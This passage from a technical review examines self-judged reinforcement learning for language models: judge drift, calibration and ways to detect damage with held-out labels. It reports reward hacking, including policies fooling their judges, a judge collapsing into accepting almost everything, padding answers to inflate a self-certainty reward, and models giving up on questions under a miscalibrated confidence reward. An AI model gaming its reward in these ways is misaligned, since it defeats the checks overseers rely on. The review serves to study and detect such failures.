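The more closely the judge's weights followed the policy's, the more ranking ability the judge lost, as expected if the shared updates cause the damage. But the panel's score stopped improving once the judge was mostly isolated from those updates. The remaining loss, a little over half a unit, comes from the policy fooling the judge, and freezing the judge doesn't remove it.

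### What a frozen judge loses

A frozen judge keeps its accuracy on old answers, but during training it has to score new ones. Chen and Pan measured the Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) between the frozen judge's ranking of the policy's current images and the outside panel's ranking. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy moved about 12 nats from its starting point, a decline they call *staleness*. The judge's AUC on the fixed probe set did not change, so a developer who checks only old answers won't see staleness.

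Part of the fall could be a statistical effect. Training pushes the policy towards images that the judge scores highly, so the scores may bunch together, and a correlation shrinks when one of its two quantities hardly varies. If the spread of the judge's scores shrinks to a fraction u of its original size, and the relationship between the two scores is linear, a correlation r becomes

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

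This effect alone would reduce 0.76 to 0.18 only if u were about 0.16. The scores probably didn't bunch that tightly, because the images in each group stayed about 90% as varied as before training, although variety in images is only an indirect guide to variety in scores. Most of the fall probably reflects real errors on the new images.

Chen and Pan trained the policy over five rounds of 2,000 steps, updating the frozen judge between rounds. At each update, the judge labelled the policy's current images, trained on its own labels, and was frozen again. Its agreement with the panel recovered each time and then decayed, and the recoveries became weaker, peaking at 0.50 after the first update and 0.19 after the fourth. This makes sense, because the labels include the judge's current mistakes and nothing identifies them as mistakes.

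*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that drive cars. After one round of training, the gap between the judge used in training and a sealed test judge was 0.095 when the training judge had learned from its own labels, and 0.045 when it had learned from true ones. In every seed, the judge that had learned from its own labels approved a new driving policy that did worse in an unseen city than the policy it replaced.

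A frozen judge doesn't always go stale, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used one to score answers from Qwen3-1.7B throughout training, and compared 25,600 of the judge's scores per run with an answer key. The difference between average reward and actual accuracy stayed flat, even though the judge had been adjusted beforehand only on answers from four other models. This is a weaker test than a correlation, because a judge can get the average right while ranking individual answers badly. But it shows that a policy can change throughout a run without producing answers that a frozen judge badly overrates.

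### What happened with language models

The largest drop with a live language-model judge is the always-yes collapse that Dash and colleagues report, in which IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. They inferred from the policy's falling accuracy that the judge came to pass almost everything, but did not measure this. A program could check the constraints in the training prompts, so counting how often the judge passed an item that the program failed would have tested the explanation directly.

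The judge was also poor before any drift could occur. Over 200 steps, the policy didn't improve when the frozen copy of the starting model graded it, but its IFEval score rose to 82.4% when GPT-OSS-20B graded it against the same checklists. The frozen copy is therefore a low baseline. The experiment shows that unprotected self-judging can do serious harm, but not how a good judge would change under the same training.

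Rentschler and Roberts got similar results with live and frozen judges, and concluded from this that training has "limited impact on evaluation quality". This is also an inference, because they compared the accuracy of the two policies, not of the two judges.

Policy accuracy becomes a poor test of the judge once the policy is good. The experiments used six sampled answers per problem. If the policy is right 95% of the time on every problem, all six answers are correct in 74% of groups, and the share is higher if the mistakes cluster on hard problems. In those groups, the judge can't reward a wrong answer over a right one, however bad it has become. Early in training, when accuracy was around 30%, most groups contained both right and wrong answers, but the live judge had hardly changed by then. The later collapse would have been a better place to look for drift, but that long experiment used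 a live judge, and the paper reports no matching run with the frozen copy.

#### Checking the judge's verdicts during training

Two studies examined the judgments themselves in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *DRACO* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to complete errands in simulated apps, such as approving payment requests from friends. GPT-5.4 graded each attempt against a list of criteria, and its grades provided the reward. The researchers then gave the same grading questions to a checkpoint of the policy from each training step and compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's. The policy's verdicts never affected the reward, so any change in how it judged was a side effect of learning to complete the errands.

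| | First quarter of training | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria that GPT-5.4 marked as failed | 31.5% | 23.8% |
| Share of those that the policy passed | 22.1% | 34.9% |
| False passes as a share of all verdicts | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Overall agreement with GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 89.0% |

The false-pass share in the third row is the product of the two rows above it. The policy missed a much larger share of the remaining failures, but overall agreement hardly moved because the attempts improved and left fewer failures to miss. A developer who tracked only agreement would have overlooked the increase. The policy rarely failed an attempt that GPT-5.4 passed, and this didn't become more common.

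The increase in missed failures in the table could come from judge drift or from changes in the questions. GPT-5.4 wrote new criteria as training went on, and the later ones called for finer distinctions, so even an unchanged judge might have missed more failures. A fixed probe set would have separated the two explanations. GPT-5.4's verdicts also aren't ground truth.

In another run, the policy did supply its own reward. It could reason before each verdict, and a criterion counted as passed only if it passed all three separate gradings. After 100 steps, the policy completed 81.1% of the test tasks, compared with 69.4% before training and 80.0% when the reward came from the benchmark's own tests. Random rewards brought it to 74.0%, so about 5 of the 12 points gained may not have depended on the judge. A somewhat lenient live judge was still useful over a run of this length.

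*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tracked a live judge that compared pairs of attempts at programming tasks. Every 10 steps, the researchers checked 200 of its choices against those of a separate model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement, measured by F1 score, was generally between 0.6 and 0.7, where guessing would get about 0.5. Late in training, agreement fell somewhat while the policy kept improving. But both attempts in each pair had already passed all the tests, and the judge decided only which one showed better working habits, so a worse judge couldn't reward a program that failed.

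### When the frozen score was the weaker one

Zhao and colleagues trained policies with a reward for self-certainty, which measures how strongly a model favors some next tokens over others. The reward held up longer when it was computed with the policy's current weights than with frozen ones. The policy trained on the frozen score exploited it by answering the question and then appending a different problem that it had already solved. Its answers suddenly became much longer, and its accuracy collapsed.

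The exploit works because self-certainty is an average over tokens. Suppose an answer of 200 tokens has an average certainty of 12, and the policy adds a familiar, easily predicted solution that is also 200 tokens long and averages 20. The combined average is 16, so the reward rises by 4 without any change to the answer.

Zhao and colleagues say the live score is resistant because it evolves with the policy. A more specific explanation, which they don't test, is that live scoring reduces the benefit of padding. As training makes the policy more certain of everything it writes, the live score of an ordinary answer might rise from 12 to 18, for example, and the same padding would then add only 1 point. The frozen score would still rate ordinary answers as the original model did, so padding would remain attractive. If this explanation is right, live scoring would delay failure rather than prevent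 it, and other researchers' longer runs on self-certainty did eventually fail.

After training, the live score also separated right answers from wrong ones well. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the gap in certainty between correct and incorrect answers was larger for the policy trained on its own certainty than for a policy trained with true answers. But each policy scored its own answers, so the answers may have become easier to tell apart without the scoring improving.

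But training collapsed when Zhao and colleagues let the gradient pass through the score, by optimizing certainty directly as a loss instead of using it as a fixed reward for each answer. This supports the advice to block gradients through a live judge, although here too the score was certainty, not a judgment about truth.

### Early reports that judging improves

A model might become a better judge as it becomes a better writer. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model grade its own answers on a five-point scale, used the grades to choose preference pairs for DPO, and then repeated the process with the newly trained model as the judge. The judge agreed with human rankings of pairs of answers 78.7% of the time before the first round of self-reward, 80.4% after it and 81.7% after the second.

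This is evidence against the view that shared weights always make the judge worse, but the gain is small. A much larger increase, from 65.1% to 78.7%, came from ordinary supervised training on examples of graded answers, before the model trained on its own rewards. Because the test answers stayed the same throughout, the test is a good check for drift, but it can't show whether the judge had begun to overrate the policy's new answers.

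*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) extended the method by also training the model's judging. The model compared pairs of its own judgments, and training made the preferred judgments more likely. The policy's answers improved, but the judge's scores shifted towards the top of its five-point scale. A uniform shift does not directly harm DPO, but when most answers score near 5, the judge is less able to score one above another.

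### What could explain the disagreement

These experiments differ in several ways at once, and none isolates the cause. The clearest difference is the type of score. Self-certainty describes the policy's own state, so a live score stays up to date by definition, while a frozen one measures how certain an older model would have been. The correct verdict on an answer's truth doesn't change when the policy does, so a live judge of truth has no built-in advantage, and any change in how it ranks old answers makes it either better or worse. The result from Zhao and colleagues is therefore poor evidence for choosing a live P(True) judge.

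The task may also determine whether training the policy helps or harms the judge. A model that learns to solve arithmetic problems can use what it learned to check them, which might offset other damage to its judgment. Learning to draw images that score well may help much less with reading them. This would fit the contrast between Rentschler and Roberts's results and Chen and Pan's, but it is a guess.

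The length of training matters because drift accumulates. In Chen and Pan's intermediate arrangement, the judge lost 0.056 of AUC when it followed the policy for 250 steps and 0.18 when it followed for all 2,000. With 300 probe pairs, the smaller loss is barely distinguishable from noise in a single run. The self-judging run in *DRACO* lasted only 100 steps. The size of a step varies between studies, so these counts give only a rough idea of how soon drift should appear, but a short run without visible drift is weak evidence that a longer one would show none.

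The outcome also depends on whether training acts on the text of the judgments and what it rewards there. Yuan and colleagues' judge improved most when it trained on graded examples, and Wu and colleagues' judge gave higher scores after training on judgments that the model itself preferred. Training on the verdicts may also have contributed to the collapse that Dash and colleagues saw. Their protected version, which trains the judge partly on correct labels, didn't collapse in runs of 100 steps. But a judge can deteriorate even when training never rewards its verdicts, as Chen and Pan's live judge did.

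Starting accuracy is a less convincing explanation. Zhou found the largest gaps between the judge's verdicts and the truth where the policy started with the most mistakes. But Rentschler and Roberts' policy started at about 30% accuracy and still passed 90% with a live judge, while Dash and colleagues' policy started at 74% and collapsed.

The judge's starting ability may matter more. The judge on school mathematics could already tell which answers were better, whereas the policy learned nothing from a frozen copy of Dash and colleagues' starting model. Even a capable judge can get worse, though. Chen and Pan's started with an AUC of 0.81 and lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

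## Whether the judge's probabilities stay calibrated

AUC depends only on the order of a judge's scores, so a judge can keep the same AUC while its probabilities stop matching how often answers are correct. This matters most to a developer who accepts every answer above a fixed threshold or sends low-scoring answers to human reviewers.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Sort N scored answers into bins, for example scores from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. If bin b holds n_b answers with an average score of conf_b, and a share acc_b of them is correct, then

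$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

An ECE of 0.10 means that the scores in a bin differ from the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points on average. The Brier score, which appeared earlier as a reward for self-written grades, averages the squared difference between each score s_i and its label c_i:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - c_i)^2$$

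Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. A judge that gives every answer the same score can still have an ECE of zero, but the Brier score also penalizes failing to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Damage that rescaling can and can't repair

Suppose a judge scores 100 answers, half of them correct. It gives a probability of 0.2 to 40 answers, of which 8 are correct, 0.5 to 20 answers, of which 10 are correct, and 0.8 to 40 answers, of which 32 are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. Training then makes it more lenient, multiplying its odds of "yes" by 16 for every answer. Odds of 1 to 4 become 4 to 1, so a score of 0.2 becomes 0.80. Likewise, 0.5 becomes 0.94 and 0.8 becomes 0.98.

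| Judge | Scores of the three groups | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Lenient | 0.80, 0.94, 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Lenient, then rescaled | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Order lost | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Order lost, then rescaled | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

The lenient judge ranks the answers exactly as before, so it is no worse at telling them apart, but its Brier score is now worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 every time. With a threshold of 0.5, it used to accept 60 answers and now accepts all 100, so the judge-truth gap grows from 10 points to 50.

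*Platt scaling* repairs this kind of damage. It fits two numbers, a and b, on labelled answers and replaces each score s with

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right)$$

Here a = 1 and b = −log 16 restore the original scores. When a is positive, the formula keeps answers in the same order, so it can't help a judge that no longer ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. In the last two rows of the table, half of the answers in each group are correct, whatever their score. The best rescaling sets a to zero and gives every answer 0.5. This reduces ECE to zero, but the judge still can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

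Leniency of this kind can also slow training. The gap between the top and bottom scores has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.18. This doesn't change the DPO pairs, but with P(True) as the reward, GRPO without division by the standard deviation would make updates less than a third as large.

### Confidence in an answer's tokens is not P(True)

Papers use the word "confidence" for two different probabilities. One is the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer as it writes them. The other is P(True), the probability it assigns to the finished answer being true when asked about it separately. Training can change one without changing the other.

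Rewarding a model for answers that are actually correct pushes the token probability of its favored answer toward 1. Suppose a model faces many questions with two possible answers, and the answer it favors is right 60% of the time. If it writes that answer 60% of the time and the other one 40% of the time, its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. If it always writes its favorite, its accuracy is 60%. The reward therefore pushes token probabilities well above the 60% accuracy of the answers, but the same model could still give a P(True) of 0.6 when asked whether its answer is correct.

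Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed this rise in Qwen3-8B after training it on mathematics using GRPO and an answer key. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its own text, not as P(True). Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, and AUC fell from 0.796 to 0.749.

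ECE can fall in an overconfident model because accuracy catches up with confidence, so Ma and colleagues also measured the error only in bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The direction of these changes is more dependable than their size, because the reported figures are inconsistent. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, which would be 0.39 before training and about 0.38 after it, so the confidence curve and the benchmark averages must come from different measurements. The overconfidence error after training is also larger than the ECE, which is impossible under the paper's formula.

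When Ma and colleagues asked the model to write its confidence as a number instead, ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372, but AUC also fell, from 0.609 to 0.532, which is close to chance. An answer-key reward can therefore leave a model less able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, even when the reward involves no self-judgment.

### Three training methods on the same labels

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) did measure P(True). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps with supervised learning, GRPO or DPO, on the same labelled data each time. On four classification tasks, they measured the probability of the label the model chose. On mathematics and trivia questions, the model answered and then replied "Yes" or "No" when asked whether its answer was correct. The table gives only these P(True) results, with ECE first and AUC second.

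| Training | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TriviaQA with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.069 / 0.773 | 0.255 / 0.829 | 0.158 / 0.863 |
| Supervised | 0.030 / 0.897 | 0.050 / 0.908 | 0.066 / 0.924 |
| GRPO | 0.052 / 0.799 | 0.191 / 0.869 | 0.150 / 0.886 |
| DPO | 0.047 / 0.629 | 0.172 / 0.851 | 0.123 / 0.850 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of the model's confidence. On these tasks, however, GRPO improved both calibration and discrimination, though by much less than supervised training did. On GSM8K, DPO improved calibration, with ECE falling from 0.069 to 0.047, but worsened discrimination, with AUC falling from 0.773 to 0.629.

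Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE after GRPO to higher accuracy. That can't be the main reason on TriviaQA without documents, where accuracy rose by only 0.2 points while ECE fell by 0.064. A better explanation is that the training data included questions about whether a shown answer was correct, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the model gets the most reward on average by always replying "Yes". Such a reward pushes P(True) toward 1 when the chance of being correct is above about 50%, and toward 0 when it is below.

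After GRPO, the scores were mostly close to 0 or 1. The lower-scoring half of the TriviaQA answers had an average P(True) of almost 0, although 24% of them were correct. The top 40% had an average of almost 1, and 89% of those were correct. Supervised training avoids these extremes because its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right verdict. On average, that loss is lowest when P(True) matches the fraction of answers that are correct.

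This study trained the verdicts directly on labels, so it is weaker evidence about P(True) as a reward than the table might suggest. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had also gone through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the top row already reflects the effects of that training. The DPO run used empty text as the rejected answer to mathematics and trivia questions, which is unlike ordinary preference training.

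### Rewards that ignore or oppose the truth

Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) found no significant change in calibration when a model was rewarded for agreeing with false answers. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B for 750 steps of GRPO with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus a bonus for confident wording. Expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103 after training, compared with 0.097 for the starting model, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38). The experiment measured the calibration of the probability assigned to the chosen option's letter, not P(True).

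The training may have been too weak to test whether rewarding agreement harms calibration. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that it kept resisting the reward. After Sahoo rescaled each model's probabilities on 200 labelled questions, the model trained to agree had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042, compared with 0.037 for a control trained on correct trivia answers. Sahoo reads this difference as a sign of lasting damage. But the starting model's ECE was higher than both, at 0.060, so the comparison gives no good reason to think the reward did harm.

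Rewarding a model for its own certainty doesn't always ruin calibration. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) had a frozen model write ten solutions to each question. They used no correctness labels and preferred the solutions whose final-answer tokens had the largest probability lead over the next most likely tokens. They then measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the trained models' confidence in their answer tokens. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.051 with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, but rose to 0.188 with DPO. Accuracy stayed at about 97% in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. On GSM8K, PPO hardly changed the ECE of Gemma 2 or Qwen 2.5.

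*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026) studies a setup closer to self-judged training, in which an agent's evaluations of its own actions supply part of the reward. The agent became overconfident when no further reward tied these evaluations to real task completion. The paper compares the share of positive evaluations with the share of completed tasks, which shows that the verdicts were inflated but not how the probabilities behind them changed.

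### Attributing the damage to self-judgment

Worse calibration after self-judged training doesn't show that self-judgment caused it, because rewarding answers that match an answer key can also change calibration. A developer needs a matched run with the same starting model, questions, optimizer and number of steps, but with rewards based on the answer key. If ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.30 in the self-judged run and from 0.10 to 0.22 in the matched run, only 0.08 of the increase can be attributed to self-judgment.

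The judging prompt has to stay the same too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own output than when a user supplies it.

Even a matched run can mislead if the two policies end with different accuracy. In the example of 100 answers, a correct answer was four times as likely as a wrong one to score 0.8. With half of all answers correct, 80% of the answers scoring 0.8 are correct. If the judge scores right and wrong answers as before but the policy's accuracy falls to 20%, only 50% of them are correct, and if accuracy rises to 80%, 94% are. A frozen judge can therefore lose its calibration even if the policy hasn't found a new way to exploit its errors. Having both judges score the same fixed answers removes this effect from the comparison.

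*Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports a case that fits this pattern. Its frozen judge, Platt-scaled beforehand on labelled mathematics answers, had an ECE of 0.074 on the policy's answers during training, with scores slightly too low. In another run, on problems that the policy mostly failed, the same judge's scores averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. ECE was 0.11, although AUC was still 0.89. The paper proposes refitting the two scaling parameters on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but doesn't test this.

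That judge had a specially trained output layer. The experiment also included an ordinary judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, with its score read from next-token probabilities, as P(True) is. Its ECE during training was 0.141, even after the same rescaling. When the researchers applied the rescaling parameters fitted on mathematics to general knowledge, graduate-level science, instruction following and code, this judge's ECE got worse in all four. The company that built the specialized judge ran the comparison, which is a reason for some caution about its advantage, but developers still have good reason to refit a P(True) judge's rescaling for each kind of question.

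This is the closest thing to a record of calibration during training, and it covers a separate, frozen judge for 100 steps. No study has tracked the calibration of P(True) through a long run that used P(True) as the reward. It is unknown whether such a run would damage calibration more than one rewarded using an answer key.

### Why rewarding calibration needs labels

A developer can also train for calibration directly with a *proper scoring rule*, such as the negative Brier score or the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states s, the average Brier reward is

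$$-(s-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

Under a quadratic scoring rule, a model that assigns probability s to an answer that is correct with probability p gets an average reward of −(s − p)² − p(1 − p). This is highest at s = p, so the rule is proper. The true probability p enters the formula only through the correctness labels. If the developer replaces each label with the model's own verdict, which is "yes" with probability q, the average reward becomes −(s − q)² − q(1 − q). If training can move both s and q, the reward reaches its maximum of zero when both are 0 or both are 1, so the model gets the most reward by becoming certain, whether or not the answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* makes the same point about self-generated rewards in general, arguing that errors an independent source would expose become systematic.

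A policy can be trained on another model's scores instead of labels, but it then learns to predict that model. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give its answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, their measure of agreement with GPT-5.4 rose from 0.517 to 0.609. They call this calibration, but it is calibration to GPT-5.4's scores, not to the truth. If a judge accepts 90% of answers of some kind and only 60% of them are correct, a policy calibrated to the judge's verdicts will give those answers a probability of 0.9 rather than 0.6.

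### How a reward for accuracy and confidence can fail

Even with labels, a scoring rule is unsafe as the only reward for a model that also writes the answers. If the model states the true probability p that its answer is right, its average Brier reward is −p(1 − p). This reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so the easiest way to get the maximum is to write nonsense and state a confidence of 0.

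The obvious remedy is to add a reward for correctness. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, examine a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus k times the squared error of the stated confidence. A model that does its best and reports its confidence honestly then earns, on average,

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

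With k = 1 this equals p², so a better chance of being right always earns more. With k = 2 it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. If the model has a 25% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns −0.125 on average. Writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model does better by not answering. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove that, for proper scoring rules, avoiding this requires a correct answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one when both are given with almost no confidence. Here those rewards are 1 − k and 0, so k can't exceed 1.

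The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer questions and write its confidence as a number. The table shows accuracy on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied documents. To make this version, the researchers randomly removed two documents per question.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
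| Correctness minus the Brier penalty (k = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty (k = 2) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With k = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. The same reward did almost no harm on BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems, but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on the harder DeepMath-103K. Evaluators could also miss that a model has given up on some questions if its accuracy on the others rises enough to lift the average.

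A reward that doesn't encourage giving up can still lower accuracy somewhat. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that combined correctness with a Brier penalty. This brought the ECE of its written confidence down to 0.139, but accuracy averaged 56.5%, compared with 60.4% for the best run rewarded only for correctness. They prove that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model whose confidence is higher on correct answers, because making those answers more likely also raises average confidence. Their own method rewards the answer's tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens separately for how accurately they predict that correctness. It reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, but still needed a correctness label for every answer.

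## Detecting the damage with held-out ground truth

Held-out labels let a developer tell whether rising reward in a self-judged run comes from better answers, answers that fool the judge, or drift in the judge. Before training starts, the developer has to save a copy of the original model or record its answers and verdicts, because neither can be recovered once training has overwritten the only copy.

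### Scoring old and new answers with both judges

1. Save a copy of the model before training. This copy is the starting judge.
2. Set aside labelled questions, some from the training set and some from outside it. Keep the labels of both out of training and out of the judge's prompt.
3. Have the starting policy answer each question once, with the sampling settings used in training. Mark the answers against the key and store them as the fixed probe set.
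4. At each checkpoint, have the current policy answer the same questions, and mark these fresh answers too.
5. Have the starting judge and the current judge score both sets of answers, with the same prompt and threshold.
6. For each of the four combinations, record the AUC and the shares of wrong and correct answers accepted. Then read some of the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

With 800 questions, each checkpoint requires 800 new answers and 2,400 new verdicts, because the starting judge scores the old answers only once. A run with a frozen judge needs only 800 new verdicts, since its two judges are the same model.

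The questions from the training set matter because a model can learn a wrong answer to one question without learning anything more general. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". On training questions, the judge used to train a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so a developer who labels only new questions could miss most of this damage.

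In an invented example, a live judge's false-positive rate on the policy's own answers rises from 65% to 85%.

| Wrong answers accepted | Starting judge | Current judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers (fixed probe set) | 65% | 70% |
| New answers (current policy) | 75% | 85% |

Write f(J, A) for the share of wrong answers in set A that judge J accepts. The rise then splits into two parts:

$$f(J_t, A_t) - f(J_0, A_0) = \underbrace{f(J_0, A_t) - f(J_0, A_0)}_{\text{fooling}} + \underbrace{f(J_t, A_t) - f(J_0, A_t)}_{\text{judge drift}}$$

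Fooling accounts for 75 − 65 = 10 points, since only the answers differ between those two cells. Judge drift accounts for 85 − 75 = 10 points, since only the judge differs.

The split depends on which change comes first. If you change the judge first, drift on the old answers is 5 points and fooling under the current judge is 15. The current judge has lost more accuracy on the answers the policy writes now than on those it used to write. Chen and Pan's probe set measured drift on old examples. This shows clearly whether the judge has changed, but it can understate the harm on the answers that training is rewarding. Reporting all four numbers is safest.

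A rise in the right-hand column may only mean that the model now accepts more answers overall. If the share of correct answers accepted has also risen and the AUC hasn't moved, raising the threshold will undo most of the change, but it won't if the AUC has fallen.

The judge's false-positive rate can rise even if the policy hasn't found any new way to fool it, because the rate also depends on which questions the policy gets wrong. Suppose the starting policy makes 500 mistakes. Half are on easy questions, where the judge accepts 50% of them, and half are on hard questions, where it accepts 80%, so the false-positive rate is 65%. If the policy learns to solve 200 of the easy questions and nothing else changes, 50 easy and 250 hard mistakes remain, and the rate is 75%. Comparing only the 300 questions that the policy gets wrong both times removes this effect, since the rate on those is 75%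 before and after. Both sets should therefore use the same questions.

Errors in the labels matter most when the policy is accurate. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and a checking program marks 2% of the correct ones as wrong because of their formatting, even a perfect judge will seem to accept 18 of the 118 answers marked wrong, or 15%. Yue and Vance counted an answer as right if either the answer key or a second check by a strong model accepted it. Human annotators agreed with that second check on 93% of items.

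### How many labels each checkpoint needs

Only wrong answers count towards the false-positive rate, so their number limits what a developer can detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each checkpoint needs about this many wrong answers:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 0.65 to 0.75 requires 7.84 × 0.415 / 0.01, or about 325, wrong answers. A policy with 60% accuracy has to answer about 800 labelled questions to produce that many.

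| Rise in false-positive rate | Wrong answers needed | Questions at 60% accuracy | Questions at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 1,370 | 3,430 | 13,700 |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 325 | 810 | 3,250 |
| 0.65 to 0.85 | 70 | 175 | 700 |

The last column is a problem for successful runs, because a policy that improves leaves fewer mistakes to examine. Sampling several answers to each question helps, but less than adding the same number of new questions would, since models often repeat their mistakes. Zhou's test with a frozen judge used 128 questions and had about 100 wrong answers. That was plenty to detect the large rise Zhou found, but a rise from 0.65 would have to be about 17 points or more for a sample of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

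Drift takes fewer labels to detect than fooling because both judges score the same answers, so the developer counts only the answers on which their verdicts differ. Suppose that, of 110 wrong answers, the current judge accepts 13 that the starting judge rejected and rejects 2 that the starting judge accepted. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split this lopsided towards acceptance would occur only 0.4% of the time. When the judges disagree this rarely, about 110 wrong answers give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point rise in the acceptance rate, which is a third of the number needed to detect fooling.

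A judge that accepts no wrong answers in a test may still accept some in use. After zero errors in n cases, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

$$\frac{3.84}{n + 3.84}$$

Zhou reports that a judge that had to solve each problem itself accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With that many cases, the upper limit on the acceptance rate is 1.0%, so the data don't establish a rate of zero. This limit assumes the cases are independent, but Zhou's came from repeated tests on the same 128 questions. If all the answers to a question succeeded or failed together, the limit would be nearer 3%. A rate of 1% could also grow during further training, which reinforces whichever mistakes the judge accepts.

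### Why old labels can't correct new scores

A developer might hope to label answers once and then use the judge's own verdicts to estimate accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes measuring a judge's true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f on answers that people have also labelled. If the judge accepts a share s of some other set of answers, the estimated accuracy of that set is

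$$a = \frac{s - f}{t - f}$$

This correction can go badly wrong during self-judged training. Before training, Zhou's judge had t = 0.964 and f = 0.651. In the run where it was fooled least, it accepted 91.8% of the trained policy's answers. With the old rates, the formula gives an accuracy of 85%, but the true accuracy was 20%.

With rates measured on the new answers, the formula gives the right result, but it divides by t − f, which is only 0.059, so an error of one point in the accepted share would move the estimate by 17 points. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also notes that the standard error grows as t − f shrinks. It found that the correction stayed accurate when the proportion of correct answers differed between the labelled set and the test set. A change in accuracy alone therefore does no harm, but a change in the kind of mistake does. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge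 Evaluation* (2026) leaves systematic differences in response style between the two sets to future work. Labelling a random sample of 100 new answers is simpler, and if the policy is 20% accurate, it estimates that accuracy with a standard error of 4 points.

### Controls

The matched run rewarded from the answer key shows how much of a change in calibration or a rise in the false-positive rate comes from self-judgment. It also shows how much the policy could have learned from correct rewards.

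That second use can considerably change how large the damage appears. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Only 124,416 different requests were possible, so the researchers could compute exactly which features determined each decision and give every explanation a true score. One training reward depended only on whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing extra features did not lower the reward.

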